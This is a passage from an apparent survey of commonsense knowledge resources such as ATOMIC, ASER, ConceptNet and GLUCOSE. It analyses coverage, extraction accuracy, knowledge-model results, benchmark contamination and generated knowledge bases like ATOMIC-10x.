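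Earlier work on text alone suggests that scale overcomes part of the bias. *The World of an Octopus* (2021) reports that writers mention colour less often for objects that have one typical colour than for objects that come in several. But *Do ever larger octopi still amplify reporting biases?* (Liu, Eisenschlos and colleagues, 2022) found that the large models PaLM and GPT-3 were much better than smaller ones at naming an object's typical colour. *Event knowledge in large language models* (2022) suggests that models easily recognise impossible events, which are almost absent from text, but have more trouble telling likely events from unlikely ones because writers over-report the unlikely.

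### Looking for ATOMIC's entries in ASER

Researchers can check how much of a resource appears in text by searching for its entries, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022) did for ATOMIC in *ASER*. ASER's software labels the links between its events with relations such as Reason, Result and Precedence, based on connecting words like "because" and "then".

ATOMIC and ASER word their events differently, so the team first rewrote ATOMIC's. They replaced PersonX and PersonY with words such as "I", "she" or "person", and gave each tail a subject. For example, (PersonX feels hungry, xWant, to eat) becomes a pair of clauses such as "she feels hungry" and "she eats". ASER's software then converted the clauses to its standard format, and a program looked for identical strings.

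The table gives the results by relation. A path of one step means that ASER links the two events directly.

| Relation | Nodes found (%) | Entries with both ends found (%) | Average shortest path (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAttr | 95.8 | 53.67 | 2.38 |
| xReact | 88.7 | 52.66 | 2.25 |
| oReact | 87.3 | 51.53 | 2.22 |
| oWant | 61.6 | 36.95 | 2.47 |
| xWant | 58.8 | 30.60 | 2.59 |
| xNeed | 52.9 | 24.91 | 2.67 |
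| xIntent | 33.8 | 21.06 | 2.56 |
| xEffect | 33.1 | 21.81 | 2.51 |
| oEffect | 31.1 | 25.36 | 2.41 |
| Reported average | 62.9 | 35.91 | 2.44 |

Descriptions and feelings have the highest coverage because their tails are mostly single adjectives, which are easy to find in clauses like "he is happy". The tails for effects and intents are longer and more varied.

The 35.91% in Zhang and colleagues' middle column is the share of ATOMIC's entries whose head and tail both occur somewhere in ASER, possibly in unrelated documents. Because the column is labelled "edges", a reader could mistake this for the share of entries that text states. ASER contains 56.3% of ATOMIC's heads and 62.9% of its tails. If finding the head and finding the tail were independent, both would occur for 0.563 × 0.629, or 35.4%, of the entries. This is almost exactly the reported figure, which therefore adds little to the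 separate rates for heads and tails.

The path lengths say more about the links. An average of 2.44 steps means that many pairs have no direct link, but the paper doesn't report how many do. If no path were longer than three steps, the share of direct links, p, could be at most:

p + 3 × (1 − p) = 2.44, so p = 0.28

That is 28% of the pairs, or about 10% of ATOMIC's entries. If some paths had four steps, the limit would rise to 52% of the pairs, or 19% of the entries.

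Zhang and colleagues conclude that a program could infer a decent share of ATOMIC's relations within a few steps. However, ASER includes very common events such as "I think", which link to many others, so two unrelated events can easily be two steps apart. The path lengths would be more informative if they were compared with those between randomly paired events.

Even a direct link between two events may not state the relation that ATOMIC records. The paper lists 35 matching pairs as examples. In 14, including winning the lottery and becoming rich, the only label is co-occurrence, which means that the two events appeared together without a more specific relation. In another ten, the only label is Conjunction, the relation that "and" expresses. Only four pairs, including being unable to sleep and being stressed, have a label for a reason or a condition. Writers evidently mention winning the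 lottery and becoming rich together but leave readers to infer that one leads to the other.

The search also misses some knowledge that is in the text. Exact matching overlooks paraphrases, and ASER leaves out links that have no connecting word ("I was hungry. I had lunch.") because the best available software identified them correctly only 57% of the time. The results also depend on the version of ASER. The same node percentages appear in an earlier paper that used a core of 27 million events and 10 million links. The full graph now has 438 million events and 648 million links and would probably contain more of ATOMIC.

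### Generating ATOMIC-style entries from ASER

The earlier paper, by Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), *DISCOS*, treats ASER's links as raw material for new entries. The method has three steps after the rewriting:

1. For each ATOMIC relation, a program selects the ASER links that fit its order in time. For an effect on PersonX, it accepts "A, then B" or "B because A", but not the reverse. It also accepts A and B joined by "and".
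2. It compares the pronouns. If both events have the same subject, the pair is a candidate for a relation about PersonX, and if the subjects differ, for a relation about others. The program then replaces the pronouns with PersonX and PersonY.
3. A classifier scores each candidate. It combines the wording of the two events with information about up to four neighbours of each in the graph. Its positive training examples are ATOMIC's own entries, and its negative ones are mostly random pairs of events.

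For example, the link from "I am hungry" to "I have lunch" can become (PersonX is hungry, xWant, have lunch). Fang and colleagues obtained 3.4 million entries, almost four times as many as ATOMIC has.

The classifier labeled 89% to 97% of test cases correctly, depending on the relation. But people who judged samples of the new entries accepted only 67% on average, ranging from 49.2% for xWant to 80.0% for xReact. The test was easier because most of its wrong answers were random pairs, while two events that a writer has joined with "and" are usually related even if neither causes the other.

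For events already in ATOMIC, the team compared ten tails per event from *DISCOS* with ten from COMET, the language model trained on ATOMIC. People accepted similar shares of both, but far more of *DISCOS*'s tails were absent from ATOMIC's training data (9% to 63% depending on the relation, against at most 19% for COMET). Text therefore contains much plausible material that ATOMIC's workers didn't write, at least not in the same words.

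Writers supplied pairs of loosely connected events. The classifier, trained on entries that people had written by hand, then labeled the second event as a want, an effect or a reaction. The 3.4 million pieces of ATOMIC-style knowledge therefore combine what writers stated with labels that the classifier added.

### How extraction trades accuracy for coverage

*TransOMCS* applies a similar idea to ConceptNet. A program searched ASER for sentences, or pairs of linked events, that contained all the words of any of about 207,000 ConceptNet triples. It recorded the grammatical path between each triple's head and tail, and for each relation kept about three paths that were frequent and distinctive. It then used these paths as patterns to search 37.9 million grammatical analyses. For example, "he gets good grades" and "he graduates college", joined by a Result link, match the triple (good grades,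 Causes, graduate), and the same pattern can find other causes.

The patterns are crude. The top pattern for both CapableOf and Desires pairs a subject with its verb. This makes sense for CapableOf, since a door can open, but for Desires it produces errors such as (idea, Desires, come). A classifier ranks the results to move such errors down the list. On a balanced test, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

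People judged 100 entries from each portion of the ranked list. The last column gives the estimated acceptance rate, calculated from the other figures, for the entries that each row adds to the row above.

| Portion of TransOMCS | Entries | Accepted (%) | Accepted among added entries (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 184,816 | 87 | 87 |
| Top 10% | 1,848,160 | 74 | 73 |
| Top 30% | 5,544,482 | 69 | 67 |
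| Top 50% | 9,240,803 | 62 | 52 |
| All | 18,481,607 | 56 | 50 |

ConceptNet's volunteer-written triples reached 92% in the same test. The top 1% of the extracted entries is slightly smaller and slightly less accurate than this hand-collected set, so the gain in coverage comes from entries further down the list. In the bottom half, an entry is as likely to be wrong as right. Each acceptance rate is based on a sample of 100 and could be off by up to 10 points. The 56% is also well above the 41.7% that Hwang and colleagues found for the full resource.

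ASCENT++ is more selective. Nguyen and colleagues started with 365 million web pages and used software to extract about eight billion statements by finding each verb with its subject and object. For each concept, they kept only pages that had between 3 and 40 statements about it and were similar in content to its Wikipedia article. The comparison with Wikipedia separates the bus that carries passengers from the bus in a computer network. They also dropped any statement that occurred fewer than three times. Merging paraphrases left 7.5 million statements, and a final cleaning left two million.

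That cleaning removed improbable wording, vague phrases such as "this case", and all but the 1,000 most frequent statements per concept. It raised accuracy from 82.2% to 88.4%, so it must have discarded about 4.4 million acceptable statements to remove 1.1 million bad ones. A user who can tolerate some errors may prefer the version before cleaning.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to correct for reporting bias by scoring how typical each statement is:

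typicality = 0.324 × modifier + 0.428 × frequency + 0.088 × neutrality

The modifier score depends on words such as "always" (1.0), "usually" (0.8) or "rarely" (0.1), and is 0.5 if no such word appears. Frequency runs from 0 to 1 on a logarithmic scale. Neutrality is 1 if the source sentences are unemotional and 0 otherwise, since sensational claims tend to be emotional.

Suppose many excited travellers write that elephants give rides. With a frequency of 0.8, no modifier and no neutrality, this statement scores 0.162 + 0.342, or 0.50. Suppose fewer people write, in neutral terms, that elephants usually sleep at night. With a frequency of 0.3, this statement scores 0.259 + 0.128 + 0.088, or 0.48. The two scores are almost equal despite the difference in frequency. But the formula cannot raise the score of a statement that appears twice or never, because the earlier filter has already removed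 it.

#### What companies do

Text-based and hand-built resources can favour different subjects, as one small case shows. In *Matching Tasks with Industry Groups for Augmenting Commonsense Knowledge*, Singh, Pawar and Palshikar (2025) used news from Reuters and the technology site TechCrunch to extract 2,339 triples about what companies in 24 industries do, such as "insurance companies sell insurance products". They judged 86% of these triples to be correct and found only 138 triples of this kind in ConceptNet.

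Of the 138, 90 concern businesses that ordinary people visit, namely shops, banks, and consumer services such as hotels and restaurants. Ten industries, including energy and transport, have none. Volunteers wrote about companies from a customer's point of view, whereas journalists report on what companies build, buy and launch.

The news articles often don't name the industry. For example, one sentence reports that Pacific Gas began building two nuclear power units in 1969, and the program had to infer that energy companies do this. It labelled each task by keywords and similarity of meaning, then kept tasks that were common in one industry and rare in others. Many reports about individual companies thus imply a general fact about their industry.

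The figures 2,339 and 138 differ only in size. Singh and colleagues didn't check how many of ConceptNet's 138 triples their method had found, so much of what the volunteers wrote could be missing from the news. Some of the new triples, such as banks lending overnight money, are also closer to specialist knowledge than to common sense.

### What a missing statement shows

A model may still be able to learn an entry from text even if a search finds no sentence that states it. Gordon and Van Durme list several kinds of indirect evidence. "Both my legs hurt" presupposes that people have two legs, "I hadn't slept in days" suggests that people normally sleep every day, and "The tree had no branches" would not be worth writing if most trees had none.

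A program can infer facts that writers leave out if it takes their habits into account. Work at Oregon State University is based on the idea that a writer who calls someone a Canadian citizen will rarely add that the person was born in Canada, but will probably mention a birth in Egypt. If no birthplace appears, Canada is a reasonable guess. Similarly, a model can learn from stories that characters travel before they turn up somewhere else, even if no one writes that a person can't be in two places at once. Such patterns are spread over many sentences, so a program that extracts each entry from a single sentence will miss them.

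This weakens the case for hand-built resources, but it doesn't show that text implies everything. Gordon and Van Durme warn that reporting bias may limit what anyone can learn from text. Resources such as ASER can't show where that limit lies, because they contain only what someone wrote and the software recognised. An ATOMIC entry may be missing from ASER because writers omit it, or because they express it in other words, in a sentence without a connecting word, or in a document outside the collection.

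A better test would start with entries that people wrote when asked, such as those in ATOMIC. A researcher could take a random sample of these entries and search the text collection loosely for passages that mention both events in an entry, or something close to them. Readers would then mark whether each passage states the connection, implies it or does neither. The share of entries with no supporting passage would be an upper limit on the share that the text collection omits, because the search would miss some passages and the collection is too large to read in full.

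## Testing language models on knowledge the resources do not share

Searching a text collection cannot show what a language model has learned from it, because the model can combine hints from many sentences. Researchers therefore also question models directly. ATOMIC, ConceptNet and GLUCOSE have few entries in common, so a model that answers questions drawn from all three well covers more commonsense knowledge than any one of them.

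The test has two common forms. In one, the model receives a head and a relation, such as "PersonX adopts a cat" and HinderedBy, and produces a tail. In the other, it reads a short story and answers a question about one of the sentences. People then judge whether the answer makes sense, so a paraphrase of what a crowdworker wrote, or a different but equally good answer, still counts.

### How a knowledge model works

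A *knowledge model* is a language model that researchers have trained further on a resource's triples so that it can generate new ones. Bosselut, Rashkin and colleagues (2019), in *COMET*, introduced the approach with GPT, an early OpenAI model. They wrote each triple as a sequence of words, with the head first, then the relation, then the tail. Given "PersonX goes to the mall" and xIntent, for example, the model had to predict "to buy clothes" one word at a time. Training adjusted the model to make this sum as large as possible:

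log P(word 1 | head, relation) + log P(word 2 | head, relation, word 1) + …

P is the probability that the model assigns to each word of the human-written tail. If every word had a probability of 1, the sum would reach its maximum of 0. The ATOMIC training set had about 710,000 triples.

No head in the test data appears in the training data, so a trained model can't copy an answer it has seen for the same event. It can still reuse a tail from a different event. Every triple COMET generated for the ATOMIC test was new, but only 9.7% of the tails were new. Reusing a tail is often right. For example, people feel tired after a marathon and after moving house. But it also lets a model do well with safe, general answers.

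Judges accepted 77.5% of COMET's top answers for ATOMIC, compared with 86.2% of the answers in ATOMIC itself. COMET's rate ranged from 53.0% for effects on PersonX to 92.2% for PersonX's feelings. For ConceptNet, judges accepted 91.7% of its top answers. When COMET gave ten answers to each ATOMIC question instead of one, acceptance fell to 56.5%. A good score on single answers therefore doesn't show that a model can produce most of the good answers.

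### Early results on ATOMIC 2020 and GLUCOSE

Hwang and colleagues ran the test on four resources with larger models. GPT-2 XL has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and BART has about 0.4 billion. For each combination of model and resource, crowdworkers rated 5,000 generated triples on the same scale used for the resource's own entries. The table gives the percentage they accepted. "Untrained" means the model had learned from ordinary text but not from the resource's triples.

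| Resource | GPT-2 XL, untrained | GPT-2 XL, trained | BART, trained | The resource's own entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 36.6 | 72.5 | 84.5 | 91.3 |
| ATOMIC | 38.3 | 64.1 | 83.1 | 88.5 |
| ConceptNet (commonsense subset) | 50.3 | 74.5 | 75.5 | 88.6 |
| TransOMCS | 28.7 | 26.9 | 23.8 | 41.7 |

Hwang and colleagues also tested GPT-3, then the largest language model available at 175 billion parameters, on ATOMIC 2020. They did not train it on the triples, but gave it five examples of the relation in its prompt. Judges accepted 73.0% of its answers, about 12 percentage points lower than for the trained BART, which was over 400 times smaller. They concluded that accurate hand-built knowledge remained valuable even for extremely large models.

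The largest reported change was for HinderedBy, a relation the team collected because they expected models to lack it. Judges found 1.3% of the untrained GPT-2 XL's 378 answers plausible (about five), compared with 85% of the trained BART's answers.

Training on TransOMCS made the models worse, even though its training set had 5.4 million triples and ConceptNet's had 265,000. This suggests that the accuracy of training examples matters more than their number.

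Automatic scoring alone would have made GPT-3 look weaker than the trained GPT-2 XL. BLEU-1 roughly measures what fraction of the words in a generated tail also occur in the tails that people wrote. GPT-3 scored 0.299 and GPT-2 XL 0.407, yet judges accepted almost the same share of their answers. GPT-3 presumably gave many sensible answers in words that the crowdworkers hadn't used, and a comparison of strings would have counted those answers as gaps in its knowledge.

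For GLUCOSE, Mostafazadeh and colleagues tested models on 500 sentences from stories left out of the training data. Three of their best-rated workers scored each answer from 0 (completely incorrect) to 3 (completely correct). The team prompted a GPT-2 that had not been trained on GLUCOSE with the story, the sentence and a word such as "because", and limited its choice of words where the GLUCOSE format required it. It averaged between 0.6 and 1.2, depending on the causal dimension, close to the rating "almost incorrect".

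Google's T5 model, once trained, came much closer to the human workers' scores. On attributes that enable an event, its specific statements scored 2.5, the same as the workers'. On other changes that result from an event, it scored 2.5 for specific statements and 1.7 for general rules, while the workers scored 3.0 and 2.7. Stating a rule was harder because the model had to identify which details of the story mattered. For someone making lasagna, it had to infer that what the person makes must be food before concluding that the person eats it.

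The way test questions were selected probably made the test easier. A question qualified only if three workers had given very similar specific statements, which excluded many questions with several good answers. Restating the story could also raise the model's score somewhat, because every specific statement includes a paraphrase of the selected sentence.

Mostafazadeh and colleagues also tested a version of COMET trained on ATOMIC, and it did significantly worse than the models trained on GLUCOSE. The different answer format may explain part of the gap, but training on one resource of causes and effects was not enough to answer questions from another.

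### Results by kind of knowledge

Since a single average can hide what a model lacks, Ilievski and colleagues tested RoBERTa separately on 12 of their 13 dimensions of knowledge. They turned triples from five resources into multiple-choice questions with one correct answer and two wrong ones, and first tested RoBERTa on these questions without training it on them. Then they trained a separate copy of the model on each dimension and tested each copy on two existing benchmarks: CommonsenseQA, whose five-option questions come from ConceptNet, and SocialIQA, whose three-option questions come from ATOMIC's relations.

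The first column of results shows the untrained model's accuracy on each dimension, and the other two show benchmark scores after training on that dimension. All figures are percentages. Random guessing would score 33%, 20% and 33% in the three columns, respectively.

| Dimension | Untrained RoBERTa | CommonsenseQA after training | SocialIQA after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | – | 45.0 | 47.3 |
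| Lexical | 90.1 | 49.9 | 49.0 |
| Creation | 82.4 | 49.9 | 47.8 |
| Distinctness | 77.3 | 57.2 | 50.2 |
| Utility | 67.9 | 67.4 | 54.8 |
| Part-whole | 67.5 | 63.0 | 52.6 |
| Similarity | 65.6 | 61.4 | 53.5 |
| Taxonomic | 57.0 | 62.6 | 52.2 |
| Spatial | 56.9 | 63.3 | 53.1 |
| Desire or goal | 48.0 | 65.0 | 60.0 |
| Temporal | 47.2 | 67.3 | 62.6 |
| Quality | 45.5 | 65.7 | 60.0 |
| Other relations | 37.6 | 58.2 | 51.3 |
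| All dimensions | – | 66.2 | 61.0 |

RoBERTa did best on facts about words. Apart from the vague "other" relations, it did worst on the three dimensions that ATOMIC covers. Training it on facts about words hardly helped, even with 108,000 questions, while training it on a similar number of questions about qualities raised its CommonsenseQA score by 20.7 points. Ilievski and colleagues conclude that RoBERTa had already learned most facts about words from text, but not knowledge of qualities, time and goals.

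The gap between 90.1% and 45.5% may exaggerate the difference in knowledge. A model can often recognise that "foodie" derives from "food" from the spelling alone. Questions from ATOMIC are harder partly because many tails fit many events, so a wrong option taken from another event may also be reasonable. The figure for creation is unreliable because it comes from only 17 questions, of which RoBERTa answered 14 correctly.

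The benchmark gains probably also came partly from practice at choosing among options, not only from learning facts. Training on part-whole facts raised the CommonsenseQA score by 18 points, although few everyday questions depend on which part belongs to which whole. Scores on questions about opposites improved more after training on what things are for than after training on opposites. To measure the effect of practice, a researcher could train another copy of the model on equally many questions about something irrelevant, such as the dates of battles, and see how far its score rose.

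On SocialIQA, the match between training and test mattered more. For questions about what someone intended or needed to do first, training on most dimensions improved results very little, and only training on the corresponding dimension helped much.

### Knowing something and being able to say it

A wrong answer can mean that a model lacks the knowledge or that it doesn't understand what the question requires. Hwang and colleagues distinguish between *encoding* knowledge, or storing it in the model's parameters, and *expressing* it in response to a prompt. Their test heads were absent from the training triples, so what a trained model knew about those events had to come largely from ordinary text. They suggest that the triples may have done more to teach the model how to express its knowledge than to add to that knowledge.

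In *Analyzing Commonsense Emergence in Few-shot Knowledge Models*, Da, Le Bras and colleagues (2021) tested this by training on only 69 triples, three for each of ATOMIC 2020's 23 relations. They repeated the experiment with five different training sets. The table shows the percentage of answers that judges accepted.

| Model | No examples | Three examples per relation | Full training set |
|---|---|---|---|
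| GPT-2 XL | 36.6 | 40.1 | 72.5 |
| GPT-3 (examples in the prompt) | 39.9 | 71.7 | – |
| T5, 11 billion parameters | – | 75.7 | 86.4 |

The full training set has over a million triples, but T5 came within 11 points of its best result when trained on only 69. It can't have learned from those 69 triples why someone notices a strange smell or what happens when PersonX misses class. GPT-3 gained 32 points from three examples in its prompt, which don't change its parameters. In both cases, most of the knowledge must already have been in the model, and the examples helped it produce the right kind of answer.

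Da and colleagues also found that training changed T5's attention layers most, especially in the half of the model that writes the output. Attention layers combine information from different words. The feed-forward layers, where earlier research suggests that models store facts, changed relatively little. This fits the idea that T5 was learning to express knowledge it already contained. It is weaker evidence than the acceptance rates because it depends on a particular theory of where models store knowledge.

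GPT-2 XL gained only 3.5 points from the 69 triples and reached 72.5% only with the full set of a million. The experiment can't show whether the extra triples helped it learn the task or taught it facts about everyday life.

Hwang and colleagues also trained a BART model on the triples alone, without first training it on ordinary text, and judges accepted 54.9% of its answers. That is 18 points more than for GPT-2 XL, which had been trained on eight million web pages but not on the triples. This BART model had no information about unfamiliar events except what the triples implied, so it must have relied heavily on similar wording and on tails that suit many events. Training BART on ordinary text first raised the acceptance rate by another 30 points.

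This makes GPT-2 XL's 1.3% on HinderedBy look more like a failure to express knowledge than a lack of it. Illness or a lack of money would prevent someone from doing many things, so a model that understood the task could get many answers right without knowing much about the event. The crowdworkers who wrote the HinderedBy triples were even told not to give death as an obstacle, because it would hinder every goal. GPT-2 XL probably failed to name any obstacle in most of its answers.

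A test can also credit a model with too much knowledge, since an acceptable answer may show very little. A better test would include a baseline that gives the most common tail for each relation, whatever the event. If judges accepted 50% of the baseline's answers, a model that reached 75% would deserve credit only for the additional 25 percentage points.

### Where current models stand

In *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Li and colleagues (2021) controlled for clues in the wording that let a model guess the answer. They concluded that neither making models larger nor adding a few examples to the prompt was enough to reach human-level performance.

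That conclusion no longer holds for later models on the usual benchmarks. In *CommonWhy*, Toroghi, Moradi Kalarde and Sanner (2026) describe performance on existing tests of general concepts, including CommonsenseQA and SocialIQA, as near-ideal. They therefore built a harder test, with 15,000 questions that combine everyday reasoning with facts about particular people, places and events. One question is why An Chang-ok couldn't have voted for Choi Kyu-hah to become president of South Korea. Acceptable answers are that An isn't a South Korean citizen, that An was born long after Choi took office in 1979, and that Choi didn't become president through a public election.

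The table gives the percentage of correct answers. The less familiar half of the questions is about people and things that have fewer facts in the database Wikidata.

| Model | Less familiar half | More familiar half |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67.9 | 68.5 |
| GPT-5.1 | 57.1 | 60.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 43.8 | 46.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 40.9 | 41.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 39.2 | 43.4 |

These scores are not evidence that the models lack the knowledge in ATOMIC or GLUCOSE. GPT-5.1 wrote many of the general rules behind the questions, for example that someone may not need a visa if the host country exempts that person's nationality. Two people checked each rule, and the team kept only those both considered valid. GPT-5.1 could produce such rules but still failed to answer about 40% of the questions, which also required knowing the facts and seeing which rule applied.

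The scoring may also be too strict. Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with a list of accepted causes. Two annotators had extended the list, but only with causes they both found, so it could be missing sound explanations. All five models are older than the best ones available in late 2026, which would probably score higher.

No one seems to have published a repeat of the ATOMIC 2020 test with current models and human judges, so there is no updated figure to set beside the trained BART's 12-point lead over GPT-3. But general models can express inferential knowledge without being trained on a commonsense resource. GPT-3 already scored over 70% on the test when given a few examples, and by 2026 researchers were using GPT-5.1 to write commonsense rules and employing people to filter them, whereas people had written the entries in ATOMIC.

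Hwang and colleagues' finding about accuracy has held up better, because nothing in the later work suggests that training on mostly wrong triples would help. Their advice to collect knowledge that models can't yet express still holds, but it now applies to much less of what ATOMIC contains.

### Whether added entries still help

A resource could help a model that has already learned most of the resource's contents, for example by supplying a relevant fact that the model might otherwise not use. Recent experiments give little reason to expect a large benefit for the best models, though none tests this well.

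In *Exploring the Influence of Relevant Knowledge for Natural Language Generation Interpretability*, Martínez-Murillo, Moreda and Lloret (2025) asked T5-Large to write sensible sentences containing given words. They gave the model up to five ConceptNet facts about each word. When they removed the facts that people considered most useful, the share of sentences that made sense and used all the words fell from 91% to 6%.

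But the test covered only 121 of 993 sets of words, and the team had chosen them because the model failed without ConceptNet and succeeded with it. Removing the useful facts mostly returned the model to its earlier performance. Some of the remaining facts were also misleading. For "look, watch, window", the facts about "watch" concerned wristwatches, and the model left the word out. A fairer estimate of ConceptNet's benefit is that it turned a bad sentence into a good one in 12% of the 993 cases. T5-Large is also small and old by current standards.

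Estecha-Garitagoitia, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Commonsense Generation and Evaluation for Dialogue Systems using Large Language Models*, found that examples from COMET made almost no difference. They had GPT-3.5 write replies in conversations, each expressing one of 12 relations from ATOMIC 2020, such as what a speaker wants. GPT-3.5 then tried to identify the relation from the reply. Its first guess was right 20% of the time without an example from COMET and 19% with one. Random guessing would be right 8% of the time, so GPT-3.5 was only modestly better than chance at identifying relations and could easily have missed a small benefit.

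Adding factual knowledge didn't help GPT-5.1 much either. Toroghi and colleagues tried a method that checks the model's claims against Wikidata and corrects them. Accuracy rose by 1.8 points on the more familiar half of their questions and fell by 0.9 on the less familiar half, although Wikidata contained every fact the questions required.

In *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025), the added knowledge came from the models themselves. The task was to decide whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. In one example, the first sentence describes a woman with a very big grin, and the second says she has been shot. A useful commonsense statement here is that someone who has been shot would typically show distress. Each model wrote one such statement per pair, then answered with that statement included in its prompt. The table shows accuracy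 on 2,000 pairs from SNLI, a standard collection.

| Model | No added statement (%) | Every statement added (%) | Only helpful statements added (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 69.5 | 65.9 | 73.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 76.8 | 79.2 | 85.3 |

Added statements made both models better at recognising contradictions but worse at recognising pairs with no clear connection. Llama's accuracy on these pairs fell from 57.1% to 31.5%. A statement that links two sentences apparently makes a model more likely to label them as connected, even when they are not. Irrelevant entries from ConceptNet or ATOMIC could have the same effect.

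The last column is a best case, because another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, selected the helpful statements and had access to the correct answer, which no working system would have. Even so, these gains can't have come from knowledge the models lacked, since each model generated its own statements. More likely, the statements helped each model express what it already encodes.

*ACCESS* (2025), a benchmark on causes and effects, uses a more suitable design. A model reads a GLUCOSE story and chooses the possible causes or effects of an event. One version of the prompt also includes a general cause or effect of that kind of event, taken from a graph of causal knowledge. Comparing results with and without this line shows what the extra knowledge contributes.

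A third version with an irrelevant line of the same length would make the comparison more informative, because any extra text can change a model's answers. The researcher would also need to choose the entries without looking at the correct answer. If a current model did no better with relevant entries than without them, the resource would add little useful information for that task, even if many of its entries had no match in any other resource.

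### Contamination

Current models may have been trained on the answers. ConceptNet, ATOMIC, CommonsenseQA, SocialIQA and GLUCOSE have been public for years, and developers train models on huge amounts of material from the internet. *Contamination* means that a model's training data included test material or something very close to it. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), which examines 52 tests of reasoning, notes that models quickly reach high scores on new tests, and that it is generally unknown whether this is mainly due to better models or to contamination.

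Keeping the training and test heads apart controls only which triples researchers use to turn a language model into a knowledge model. If the original model's pretraining data had included a website containing all of ATOMIC, it would still have included the test heads and their answers.

Some of the early results are free of contamination. GPT-2, BART and GPT-3 were pretrained before Hwang and colleagues collected the HinderedBy triples for ATOMIC 2020. The triples could not have been in the pretraining data, so the gains from a few examples or from training on other heads were real. For a model trained in 2025 or 2026, people outside the company that built it usually cannot rule out contamination.

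Training on ConceptNet or ATOMIC can also help a model on the benchmark based on that resource, even if the model has never seen a test question. In the experiment by Ilievski and colleagues, training on temporal knowledge, much of it from ATOMIC, raised RoBERTa's SocialIQA score from 47.3% to 62.6% without any SocialIQA training questions. The effect would presumably be smaller if the same triples were scattered among billions of other sentences in the training data.

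Contamination matters a great deal when a test is used to support the claim that models can learn commonsense from ordinary text and therefore don't need hand-built resources. If a model can answer what hinders someone from adopting a cat because ATOMIC 2020 was in its training data, its success depends partly on the crowdworkers who helped build that resource. A user who needs sensible answers may not care where they came from.

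A researcher can check whether a model is relying on material it has read by collecting new entries in the same way as the old ones. Crowdworkers would write answers about new events, and the researcher would keep these entries offline until the test. The model would answer questions about both old and new events, and judges would rate its answers without knowing which events were new. If they accepted 92% of 1,000 answers about old events and 90% of 1,000 about new ones, the gap could be chance, because the 95% margin of error for the difference is about 2.5 points. A drop to 75% would suggest that the model had relied on material it had read, provided that people found the new events no harder.

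Asking the model to complete the old entries would add evidence about whether it has seen them before. Many ATOMIC tails are one worker's odd choice of words. If a model repeatedly reproduced them exactly, for events with dozens of reasonable answers, it would almost certainly have seen them before. If it did not reproduce them, that would prove much less, because a model can learn from a triple without memorizing its wording.

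## Estimating how much commonsense a language model holds

A test measures only the knowledge that its designers thought to ask about, a problem that Giordano and Razniewski call *availability bias* in *Beyond Questions*. For example, the events in the ATOMIC 2020 test come from a list that its builders compiled, so even a high score reveals little about a model's knowledge of other events.

Researchers can avoid the problem by prompting the model to list commonsense statements. They then treat the list as another resource and compare its size, accuracy and content with those of resources that people wrote.

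### Building a knowledge base from a model's answers

West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, used GPT-3 to generate a resource called ATOMIC-10x. It covers seven relations from ATOMIC 2020: xAttr, xReact, xEffect, xIntent, xWant, xNeed and HinderedBy. They worked in five steps:

1. They chose 100 well-formed events from ATOMIC 2020 as seeds, with as little similarity in meaning as possible.
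2. They put ten of these events, picked at random, into each prompt, and GPT-3 continued the list. This gave 165,000 different events.
3. For every event and relation, a smaller version of GPT-3 wrote ten tails. The prompt contained ten examples whose wording conveyed the relation. Those for xNeed began "For this to happen".
4. They removed duplicates and unusable fragments, which reduced about 11.6 million answers to 6.46 million triples.
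5. People judged 10,000 of the triples. The team used most of these judgements to train a classifier, the *critic*, which then discarded triples that people would probably reject.

The table compares ATOMIC 2020 with the generated triples before and after filtering. The ATOMIC 2020 row covers only the seven relations. The last column leaves out tails that closely resemble another tail for the same event and relation.

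| Resource | Accepted by people (%) | Triples (millions) | Without similar tails (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC 2020 | 86.8 | 0.6 | 0.56 |
| ATOMIC-10x, unfiltered | 78.5 | 6.5 | 4.38 |
| ATOMIC-10x, light filter | 88.4 | 5.1 | 3.68 |
| ATOMIC-10x, strictest filter | 96.4 | 2.5 | 2.00 |

Even after the strictest filtering, the generated resource is four times as large as the hand-built one and more accurate. West and colleagues estimate that it cost about $6,000 to generate, compared with at least $40,000 for the crowdworkers' triples.

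Filtering improves the resource but makes it a worse estimate of what GPT-3 could produce. The unfiltered list contains about 5.1 million acceptable triples and the strictest version about 2.4 million, so the strictest filter removed about 2.7 million acceptable triples, roughly two thirds of everything it discarded.

The comparison of diversity is also less clear than the totals suggest. The unfiltered list is more than ten times as large as ATOMIC 2020, but less than eight times as large after similar tails are removed. This measure doesn't count repetition across events. ATOMIC-10x has over a million triples about how PersonX feels, but only about 2,000 different tails among them, while ATOMIC 2020 has about 12,000 different tails in 62,000 such triples. The repetition isn't an error, since many events do make people happy or tired, but it means the million triples contain far fewer than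 a million separate pieces of knowledge.

The share of new triples can also overstate novelty. If ATOMIC-10x contained all 609,000 of ATOMIC 2020's triples exactly once, more than 90% of its triples would still be new. The share of ATOMIC 2020 that GPT-3 reproduced would be more informative. As an indirect measure, West and colleagues trained a copy of GPT-2 XL on each resource and tested how well it predicted the other. The copy trained on ATOMIC-10x scored 9.31 on ATOMIC 2020, while the copy trained on ATOMIC 2020 scored 41.48 on ATOMIC-10x, where lower is better. They conclude that ATOMIC 2020 lacks much of what ATOMIC-10x contains. But a model trained on ten times as many triples may predict unfamiliar ones better whatever they contain, and the scores don't show how many triples have a counterpart in the other resource.

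The generated triples made good training data for a knowledge model. People accepted 87.5% of the answers from a GPT-2 XL trained on the most strictly filtered version, compared with 81.5% for one trained on ATOMIC 2020. But *CAR* (2023) trained two other models on ATOMIC-10x and found only marginal gains across five multiple-choice commonsense benchmarks, even with strict filtering.

### How the prompt changes the list

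In *Beyond Questions*, Giordano and Razniewski prompted 20 models to list all the facts they could about subjects drawn at random from Wikipedia. They measured *precision*, the share of a model's statements that reference texts support, and *recall*, the share of statements in those texts that the model's list covers. Precision reached 92.8%, but no model had a recall above 35%.

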